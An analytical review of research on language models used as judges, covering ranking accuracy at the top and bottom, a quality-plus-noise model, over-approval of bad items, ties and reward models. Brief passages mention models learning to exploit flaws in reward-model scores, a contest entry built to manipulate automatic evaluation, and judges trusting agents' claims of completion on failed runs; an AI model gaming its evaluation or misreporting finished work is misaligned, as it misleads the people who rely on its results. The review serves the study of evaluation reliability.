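*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of marking nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One was a simple rule that accepts any answer containing the reference text. The rule agreed only moderately with people on single answers, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

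One result in the same study goes against the claim. Most of the language-model judges ranked the nine models fairly well, with correlations above 0.7, but they separated the stronger models well and had trouble with the weaker ones. This may be because correct answers were generally easier to judge than wrong ones, as Thakur and colleagues found. Weak models give more wrong answers, so a judge that makes most of its mistakes on wrong answers will distort the weak models' scores the most.

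Whether a judge caught a bad answer also depended on how wrong the answer was. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that left out part of what the question asked for. A judge like this would usually rank a plainly false answer below a correct one, but it would approve many answers with less obvious faults. Some judges accepted even worthless answers. Llama 2 70B, for example, accepted a significant number that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

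These judges are now old, and a later comparison of chatbots gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and people rated 60 of them. The judge and the people placed the same two models at the bottom. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using judges to eliminate weak models and leaving the final choice to people.

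Their data are too limited to support that conclusion. The judge and the people had the same two models at the bottom but in opposite order, and the judge placed the people's first choice, GPT-5.1, third. That gives a reciprocal rank of 1/3 at the top and 1/2 at the bottom, while guessing would average 0.46 at either end. A random ranking would put the right two models at the bottom one time in ten. One of those two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often returned sentences that broke off in the middle, which is easy to notice. The people also rated only 12 sentences from each model.

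Researchers who study search engines have made a narrower claim, that judges order a mixed group of systems well but misorder the strongest ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes how Clarke and Dietz argued this against a report that labels from language models rank search systems much as human labels do. Clarke and Dietz called Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, "less informative for assessing progress at the top of the leaderboard". Balog and colleagues add that including more systems of widely varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't order the leaders. Clarke and Dietz also described a contest entry, built to manipulate the evaluation, that came fifth under automatic evaluation and 28th under human assessment. This kind of manipulation mainly affects the top of a ranking, since developers rarely have a reason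 to make their own system look worse.

Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, also conclude that disagreement is mainly in the top ranks. They kept some human labels from a 2020 search contest, had five language models label the remaining documents, and checked whether the contest's systems stayed in the same order. Changing the source of the labels changed the order most when they ranked systems by reciprocal rank, which depends only on the first relevant document in each system's results.

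The numbers support this conclusion only weakly. Much of the variation comes from one small model with one prompt. Without it, the correlations with the human-based order range from 0.76 to 0.85 for reciprocal rank and from 0.73 to 0.85 for NDCG, which takes the whole top ten into account. Diaz found that reciprocal rank also leaves many systems tied, so it is likely to be unstable whether humans or models supply the labels. The "top ranks" are the documents that each system lists first, which are not necessarily the best ones, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a judge recognises the best item.

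Balog and colleagues' own experiment lets us compare how accurately judges place the best and worst systems. They tested 14 systems for ordering passages, using 97 queries from two test sets. One system was a plain keyword search, and seven used a language model to reorder its results. The other six were artificial rankings built from human labels, one of them perfect and five with deliberate errors. Four versions of Google's Gemini then acted as judges and labelled the passages. The smallest gave useless labels. The labels from each of the other three produce one ranking of the systems per test set, or six in total, and the published scores are enough to calculate reciprocal ranks for both the best and the worst system.

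| Systems included | Place of the truly best | Place of the truly worst | MRR | Reversed MRR | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 6th to 8th | last every time | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Only the six artificial rankings | first every time | last three times, second from last three times | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

When ranking all 14 systems, the judges were perfect at the bottom and worse than guessing at the top. Their overall order also agreed poorly with the human order, with a tau of only 0.03 to 0.14. The main reason is that they favoured the systems that use language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro placed all seven of these above the "perfect" ranking on both test sets. Balog and colleagues call this a bias, but some of the effect was unavoidable, because the "perfect" ranking is perfect only by the original human labels and would probably score lower under anyone else's.

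Among the six artificial rankings, tau rose to 0.60 on one test set and 0.87 on the other, and the asymmetry reversed. The six results in each row of the table are not independent, because the judges belong to one model family and labelled the same passages. Still, in both comparisons, the judges were more accurate at the end where the quality gap was wider. By the human labels, the perfect ranking led the next-best system by about 0.07 on NDCG's scale from 0 to 1. The keyword search, the worst of the 14, trailed the next system by about 0.16, but the worst artificial ranking trailed the next by only about 0.03.

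## Why is it hard to choose the best among good answers?

The judges that Balog and colleagues tested were more accurate at whichever end of the ranking had the wider quality gap. In a simple model, random error produces this pattern even when the judge rates good and bad answers equally well.

### Quality plus noise

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the error on one answer is unrelated to the error on the next, and we call their standard deviation the noise. Comparing two answers involves two errors, so the standard deviation of the difference is the noise times √2. The judge therefore puts the better answer first with probability

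P(correct) = Φ(gap / (noise × √2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no gap, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows.

If four answers have true qualities of 8, 7.5, 7 and 3, and the noise in the judge's scores is 1, the judge orders the best two correctly about 64% of the time because they differ by only 0.5. It orders the worst two, which differ by 4, correctly over 99% of the time. If the qualities are 8, 4, 3.5 and 3 instead, the judge orders the best two correctly over 99% of the time and the worst two about 64% of the time.

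| True qualities | Top pair in the right order | Bottom pair in the right order | MRR | Reversed MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7.5, 7, 3 | 64% | over 99% | 0.75 | over 0.99 |
| 8, 4, 3.5, 3 | over 99% | 64% | over 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 8, 7.5, 3.5, 3 | 64% | 64% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The judge is the same in all three rows, so a measured asymmetry may come from the data rather than the judge. If a model usually answers competently and occasionally fails badly, its answers resemble the first row, and anyone who deletes the failures still benefits from the asymmetry, whatever its cause. But a dataset that resembles the second row, with a few excellent items among many poor ones, won't offer this benefit.

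The third row shows how to control for this. A researcher can pick lists in which the gap between the two best items equals the gap between the two worst. With four items, this makes the whole list symmetrical, and the model predicts equal scores at both ends. In longer lists, the other gaps must also match, counting inward from each end. If MRR and reversed MRR still differ on such lists, the cause is not the gaps but most likely the judge or the reference labels.

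Matching gaps in quality requires a scale on which they are comparable, but half a point on a ten-point scale may not mean the same at 8 as at 3. A researcher could instead define the gap by how often people agree. They could take pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers where, say, 75% of raters prefer the same answer, and compare the judge's accuracy on the two sets.

Real judges behave roughly as the model predicts. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers separately and then compare them in pairs. On pairs with tied scores, its accuracy in the direct comparison rose steadily with the gap between the answers, from 66% for small gaps to 94% for large ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested six small models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays, showing them each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter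 of pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter. In both collections, all six models were more consistent on the farthest pairs than on the closest.

The paper also notes that the gaps between answers shrink when all the answers are weak, just as they do when all are strong. On this account, good answers are hard to rank because they are alike, and bad answers that are alike should be equally hard to rank. That similarity doesn't explain why every judge reversed its verdict on some of the pairs that were farthest apart. The paper attributes those reversals to the judges applying a different standard of quality from the human raters.

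### The best of four answers to 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main experiment measured how much a judge helps when the candidates are similar. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, two of them with identical instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

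GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The difference arises because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. Best-of-n selection can't use this variation because it compares answers to the same prompt. A filter that compares items across a whole dataset can use it, but may remove difficult questions more than bad answers.

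The judge put the best answer first 31.6% of the time, when guessing would manage 25%. Landesberg also measured "recovery", the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

Recovery was 21%. GPT-5 gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the highest score. These figures imply that it scored all four answers equally on at least about a third of the prompts. Since a single answer almost never scored highest, nearly all of the judge's gain over a random choice came from ruling out weaker answers. That fits the idea that judges are more useful for rejecting answers than for choosing the best one, but the study measured only the choice of the best answer.

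Recovery also depends heavily on which answers are in the set. It rose from 21% to 67% when Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt's set. In the noise model, this can happen without any improvement in the judge. With qualities 8, 7.5 and 7 and noise 1, the judge's pick has an average quality of about 7.7 and its recovery is 40%. Adding an answer of quality 3 barely changes the pick, but it lowers the average that the pick is compared with, so recovery rises to 81%. Mistakes among good answers can also do little harm. In this example, the judge misses the best answer 45% of the time but loses only 0.3 points on average.

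Similar candidates have the opposite effect. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, as in ordinary best-of-n selection, a smaller judge's recovery was just 2%. This figure is very rough because the pilot used only 24 prompts.

GPT-5 was better at choosing between two answers when it compared them directly than when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg measured recovery of 61% with direct comparison and 21% with separate scores. When the scores tied but the reference labels preferred one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

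The improvement from direct comparison may not extend to four answers. Combining the available direct comparisons raised recovery from 21% to 51% on 3,741 prompts, but few prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six, recovery was lower with direct comparison than with scoring, falling from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40. These small tests are weak evidence about typical prompts, because GPT-5's recovery with plain scores was 80% here but 21% in the main experiment.

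Recovery also depends on the judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, it ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better still. Selection isn't necessarily easy even when answers are simply right or wrong. Recovery was 32% on 512 mathematics problems, but 87% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, which sets one acceptable answer against three worse ones.

### Does a single flaw settle the matter?

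Some possible explanations place an asymmetry in the judge itself. The most intuitive is that one plain flaw is enough to reject an answer, whereas recognising the best answer requires checking accuracy, completeness, clarity and other qualities. In the Canadian example, anyone who knows when the Earth is closest to the Sun can reject D immediately, but preferring A to B requires a view on how much explanation the reader needs.

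*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it is harder to choose between good answers than between weak ones. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model scored answers by the weighted share of criteria they met. The team compared these scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 1,000 prompts. The answer GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher in 40% of pairs from a strong model and 66% of pairs from its much weaker base version. Ties counted as errors, so 50% is not the chance level.

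This test did not match the quality gaps between answers, and a weak model's answers probably differ more in quality, so the noise model could explain the result. It does not as easily explain the effect of revising the criteria. After GPT-4.1 compared four pairs of excellent answers and revised the criteria, accuracy rose by 9 points on the strong model's pairs but by less than 3 on the weak model's. The pairs came from the same models as before, so the original criteria must have caused part of the lower accuracy on the strong model's pairs.

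The revisions also fit the explanation. GPT-4.1 more often corrected errors or added penalties for obvious mistakes after comparing merely good answers, and more often split a criterion into parts or required stronger evidence after comparing excellent ones, though these differences were mostly small. In one medical example, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring a call for urgent imaging, which only one answer included.

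However, a judge can mark an answer down for a flaw only if it detects the flaw. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges could do this with the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write reports. They copied a report, or the record of the steps behind one, and inserted one fault into the copy, such as two swapped citations or a tool call with the wrong date. Two annotators checked each of the 472 pairs. The judge scored both versions separately and succeeded only if the original scored higher.

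None of the 14 judges did well. The best success rates were 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in the use of tools and 48% for faults in the final report. Qwen3-32B never scored an original above its faulty copy on the reasoning pairs, presumably because it gave both the same score. Ties count as failures here too, so these rates don't mean that judges preferred the faulty version. They do show that one localised fault often leaves the score unchanged. (Judging one step at a time helped considerably.)

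The team then grouped each original with four to seven faulty copies and required the original to outscore all of them. Accuracy fell, most sharply for the records of agents' steps and less for final reports. Some fall is unavoidable because the judge has to get every comparison right. In the noise model, a judge that orders a pair correctly 76% of the time picks the best of six answers only 45% of the time if the other five are equally bad. The same judge would also find one faulty copy among five clean ones only 45% of the time. The fall is a good reason to distrust best-of-n selection when accuracy has only been measured on pairs, but it isn't evidence that the worst item is easier to find than the best.

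### Scores that bunch near the top

If a judge ties good answers because its scores bunch near the top, but still separates bad ones, the asymmetry is real and would remain when comparing good and bad pairs with the same quality gap. For answers of quality 8, 7.5, 3.5 and 3, such a judge would tie the top two and still order the bottom two correctly 64% of the time.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured how closely judges' scores cluster. It used 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judges rated every answer ten times. Preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10. But Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, gave even the rejected answers an average of between 7 and 8. The ratings also varied from run to run, and the least consistent judges repeated their most common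 score for an answer only 40% to 50% of the time. When the typical difference between a preferred and a rejected answer is about a point, a one-point change between runs can reverse their order.

The study measures agreement with GPT-4 both ways, once counting ties as errors and once counting them as correct. The difference between the two results is the share of ties.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
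|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 36% | 52% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

With the finer scale, Llama's correct orderings rose by 11 points and its wrong ones by only 4, so it could tell apart some answers that the coarse scale had left tied. InternLM's correct and wrong orderings both rose by about 17 points, which is what guessing would produce. Whether ties conceal useful information therefore depends on the judge.

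Some of the hidden information is in the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives a score such as 7.6 instead of 8. The study tried this on 1,000 prompts with 22 answers each, using a ranking by GPT-5-mini as the reference. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1, but it fell from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B, so the method should be checked for each judge.

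These results show that scores bunch together, but not that good answers bunch more than bad ones. Rejected answers scored high too, and the study did not compare ties among good answers with ties among bad ones. The search-passage experiments in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* suggest that judges are more often indecisive than consistently wrong, even when they choose between two passages instead of scoring them. The four models tested reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of pairs when the order was swapped, but consistently preferred the worse passage in only 4% to 10%.

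### Wrong answers with high scores

The noise model assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It examined reward models, which are judges trained to output a numerical score, on problems with checkable answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most of the reward models, the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

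Suppose a judge gives correct answers an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. With two of each, the highest correct score averages 1.56 and the highest incorrect score 1.13, so the judge will usually pick a correct answer. With ten of each, the averages are 2.54 and 3.08, and the top-scoring answer is more likely to be incorrect than correct. In the paper's experiments, the chance that at least one answer was correct rose quickly as more were generated, but the accuracy of the reward model's pick often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

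The same spread in incorrect answers' scores that makes the judge unreliable at picking the best answer makes it reliable at identifying the worst. The lowest of the ten incorrect scores averages −3.08 and the lowest of the ten correct scores −0.54, so the lowest-scoring answer is almost certainly wrong. Of the explanations considered here, this one most directly supports deleting the worst answers instead of keeping the best. However, the evidence is limited to reward models and checkable problems, and some of the extra spread may be justified, because wrong answers range from near misses to nonsense.

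Reward models can also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that the best reward models agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of its successor, but finds that even models that separate good answers from bad ones well may have this problem. Picking any one of the equally good answers does no harm, but picking by score across a whole training set can favour an irrelevant feature. The paper shows that models trained on such scores can learn to exploit that feature.

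Errors in ranking the best answers are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever scores highly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) calculates that if a judge reverses the order of the best answers, performance collapses as training moves the model further from its original state. If the judge ranks only the best 10% correctly, performance still comes close to the optimum.

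### Do people agree less about the best?

If human readers agree on which examples are bad but not on which are best, no judge could match them equally well on both. The evidence people usually cite comes from the NeurIPS conference, which in 2014 sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. So each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted, but rejected at least 82% of those the other rejected.

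That asymmetry comes almost entirely from rejections being more common. Each committee rejected about 74% of the papers, so two committees deciding at random at that rate would have agreed on about 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect for both rejections and acceptances.

Cortes and Lawrence use later citations to argue that reviewers judge weak papers better than strong ones. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, it was 0.22, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021). This is better evidence, but accepted papers probably covered a narrower range of scores, which by itself lowers a correlation. Citations also measure influence more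 than quality. In the best-worst scaling of Bavarian wildlife reports, people agreed equally well about "best" and "worst", which doesn't support the idea that weak work is easier to judge either.

The conference data do show how much opinions differ overall. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to opinions that the other reviewers did not share. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat of the experiment, run in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and the analysis suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary.

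The noise model predicts the same problem among the worst items. If quality follows a bell curve, two judges will agree less about which items are in the worst 2% than about which are in the worst half. The two versions of Georgantas's reviewing tool showed this pattern. If a filter deletes only a very small share of a dataset, which items it deletes will therefore be fairly arbitrary, unless a wide gap separates the worst items from the rest.

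## Why do judges so often approve bad items?

Suppose a judge gives every good answer a 9 and every bad answer an 8. It ranks the answers perfectly, but a user who deletes everything below 7 removes no bad answers, as with the lenient judge in the Canadian example. A cut-off of 8.5 would have removed every bad answer and kept every good one.

Real scores overlap. If good answers average 9 and bad ones 8, and the noise in both is 1, no cut-off separates them completely:

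| Delete everything below | Recall on bad items | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16% | 2% |
| 8 | 50% | 16% |
| 8.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 9 | 84% | 50% |

This judge ranks a good answer above a bad one 76% of the time, and that figure doesn't depend on the cut-off the user picks. A judge that returns "valid" or "invalid" instead of a score still has a cut-off, but the user can't see it or move it directly. Low recall on bad items can therefore mean either that the judge can't distinguish good items from bad ones, or that it can but its cut-off is too lenient.

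### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The most detailed evidence of over-approval comes from Jain and colleagues. They had fourteen language models each correct 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments, and write feedback on the faulty lines. The same models then judged all the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or described code that the student had not written.

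Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, the corrected program and the feedback. Its instructions were to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the correction, and classify each piece of feedback. Two features of this set-up may have encouraged approval. The same model wrote the correction and the feedback, so a mistaken correction could make mistaken feedback look right. The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, although it warned that some might be invalid.

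As noted earlier, most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also approved the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). In the noise model, a judge with those two rates is almost exactly as good at telling valid from invalid feedback as one that approves 96% and catches 25%. Gemini may simply have applied a stricter cut-off.

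The team also tried combining the judges' votes. A majority rule, which counts feedback as valid if at least eight of the fourteen judges approve it, caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. A veto rule, which counts feedback as invalid if at least four judges object, caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, of which 75 are invalid, the same proportion as in the study.

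| Judge | Invalid items caught (of 75) | Valid items wrongly flagged (of 925) | Precision on bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that approves 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones | 19 | 37 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 21% |
| Veto by four of fourteen | 23 | 42 | 36% |

All fourteen judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those. If each judge had missed 80% of the invalid items independently, all fourteen would have missed the same item only about 4% of the time. The judges evidently tend to miss the same items, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

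### Correcting the total without finding the bad items

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They report the largest error in these estimates, in percentage points, among the models with expert labels.

| Method | Largest error with missing verdicts | After repairing the data |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 17.6 | not reported |
| Majority vote | 14.8 | 4.8 |
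| Veto by four of fourteen | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Correction fitted on five labelled models | 1.2 | little change |

The judges had returned no usable verdict on 9.7% of items, often because they garbled a line number or misquoted the feedback. The majority rule treats a missing verdict as a failure to approve, which explains why repairing the data helped it so much. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the team's project page, gives 14.8 for the majority and 2.8 for the veto, but the majority figure is from before the repair and the veto figure is from after it. After the repair, the majority figure is 4.8, which is the fair one to compare with 2.8. The team also needed expert labels to find that the veto worked best with four objections.

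One judge underestimated how much of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus was valid by 17.6 points, putting it at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%, so the error was not due to leniency.

The fitted correction starts from a simple identity:

share approved = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Here g is the share of feedback that is valid, a is the share of valid feedback that the judge approves, and r is the judge's recall on bad items. If g is 0.925, a is 0.96 and r is 0.25, the judge approves 94.4% of the feedback. Anyone who knows a and r can calculate g from that 94.4%. The team fitted all fourteen values of g, and a and r for every judge, to the 196 observed approval shares, and used the expert labels to anchor the fit.

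Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high approval share can mean either good feedback or a lenient judge. Labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the best voting rule. With labels for five, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. (The 2.8 for the veto is the worst of six errors, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

This correction is useful for comparing models but not for cleaning data, because it doesn't identify the invalid items. The veto rule has the same limitation. At its measured rates, it would wrongly approve 52 of 1,000 items and wrongly reject 42. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid feedback would be off by only one point, but more than two thirds of the bad items would remain in the data.

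### Search results and news summaries

The four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* also erred mostly towards approval. When they judged only whether a search passage was relevant, they rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than human assessors had, and 2% to 11% of passages lower. On a four-point scale, they rated 45% to 67% too high and 5% to 12% too low. They rarely gave irrelevant passages the top grade but often gave them a middle one. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a judge can't underrate a passage that humans gave the lowest grade.

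Direct comparison helped less than one might expect, because the models could not settle on a winner in nearly a third of comparisons between a top-graded passage and an "unacceptable" one. A filter removes only what the judge rejects, so an undecided judge lets the item through. The models' confidence did not help identify these errors. In the yes-or-no task, every model put over 95% probability on its verdicts, on average, whether they were right or wrong.

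Results for summaries are more mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of machine-written news summaries by nine models and a group of crowd workers with ratings by people who develop summarisation systems. Each summary was rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and it was unacceptable on a quality if the developers gave it 3 or less. The table shows how well GPT-4, one of the best judges in the study, and the crowd workers found the unacceptable summaries.

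| Quality | Share unacceptable | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | Crowd recall | Crowd precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fluency | 7% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Relevance | 21% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The crowd workers' precision was close to the share of all summaries that were unacceptable, so their flags were barely better than random ones. GPT-4 did far better but still missed half of the incoherent summaries.

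These figures imply that GPT-4 flagged about 25% of summaries as incoherent when 41% were, but about 33% as irrelevant when only 21% were. It flagged roughly the right number as inconsistent. The same model can therefore be too lenient on one quality and too strict on another, even when it uses the same scale. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the developers had passed summaries with spelling errors that the models noticed.

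Li and colleagues then tested whether panels of judges do better. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, had found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. That result did not hold for finding poor summaries. Averaging the ratings of three strong models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet) raised F1, which combines precision and recall, on the unacceptable summaries by 0.02 to 0.03 over the best of the three. Averaging three weaker models changed F1 by between −0.03 and +0.01, leaving it far below the strong panel's (0.29 against 0.72 on consistency, for example).

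### Fluent errors

Judges catch clumsy errors more easily than polished ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. Weak models' wrong solutions were easy to reject because they often contained contradictions, while stronger models' errors were harder to detect. A judge's recall on bad items therefore depends on which model wrote them, and a test on a weak model's output will overstate how many of a strong model's errors the judge would catch. This undermines the correction by Jain and colleagues, which assumes that a judge has the same recall whichever model wrote the items.

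*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* shows that superficial cues can sway judges. The researchers added a single sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had labelled irrelevant. When that sentence was just the search query, Gemma 3 4B rated most of the passages "perfectly relevant", although Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B usually did not give that rating. Even a meaningless sentence that listed the query's words raised some models' ratings, but adding a sentence that answered the query in different words rarely earned a passage the top grade.

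A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to clinical text from a GPT model when neither can recognise the mistakes in it. It also reports that judges do not reliably detect invented facts in summaries of clinical documents, a kind of error that fluent writing hides especially well.

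### Questions the judge cannot answer

If judges miss errors because they lack the relevant knowledge, they should do worst on questions they can't answer themselves, and giving them the correct answer should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer, counting it as wrong if it contained any error. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

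Five of the models then judged the answers one at a time. The table shows their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly, no reference | Questions it had got wrong, no reference | Questions it had got wrong, with the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
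| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge's agreement was close to chance on questions it had answered incorrectly. Agreement recovered on the same questions once the judge saw the expert's answer, so the problem was mostly missing knowledge rather than the difficulty of marking answers to hard questions. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, often judged better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one.

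The reference has to be correct. When the team altered references to include a mistake, the judges rejected many correct answers, and agreement was lower than with no reference. Letting a judge write its own reference didn't reliably help on questions it had got wrong. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to such questions, using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

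Kappa doesn't show whether the judges approved too many answers or too few. A separate analysis found that, with every type of reference, the judges on average approved wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. A model that filters training examples it wrote is therefore likely to miss more errors than an independent test would suggest.

### Rare defects

When bad items are rare, a judge's flags are less precise even if its recall stays the same, but rarity could also make the judge more lenient. Suppose 7.5% of feedback is invalid, and a developer tunes a judge to make as few mistakes as possible on it. Suppose also that the judge can tell valid from invalid feedback only as well as the judges in the Singapore study. In the noise model, the best cut-off catches less than 4% of the invalid feedback, because any stricter one would add more false alarms than it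 removed misses. So if both errors count equally, a judge this inaccurate should approve almost everything.

Ordinary training may give language models this habit, but that is a guess. The calculation does show that choosing a judge by overall accuracy favours lenient ones when bad items are rare. But the results on summaries don't suggest that judges miss rarer faults more often. GPT-4 caught 71% of the inconsistent summaries, which were 10% of the total, but only 48% of the incoherent ones, which were 41%.

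### Do 2026 models still approve too much?

Recent models still often approve bad items in some tasks, and the clearest case is judging AI agents that operate a computer. For *OSReward* (2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,019 records of agents working on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team then tested 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The judges approved failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent said it had finished. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

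Failed runs made up 57% of the collection, so the rarity of failures can't explain this leniency. On the 284 hardest cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. Sun and colleagues consider the best judges reliable enough to trust but too expensive for large-scale data filtering. The judges that developers can afford to run on millions of items may therefore be more lenient than the best published results imply. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers.

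Judges do much better when they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models 600 very hard questions, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the official solutions. The judges' verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average. However, on 553 of the questions, at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed, and the team treated their shared verdict as the correct one. An error that nearly all of them made would therefore have counted as correct.

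Judges with similar accuracy also differed widely in the kinds of errors they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals. Changing the model shifted this share by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 29 points. Reducing reasoning before the verdict had no effect.

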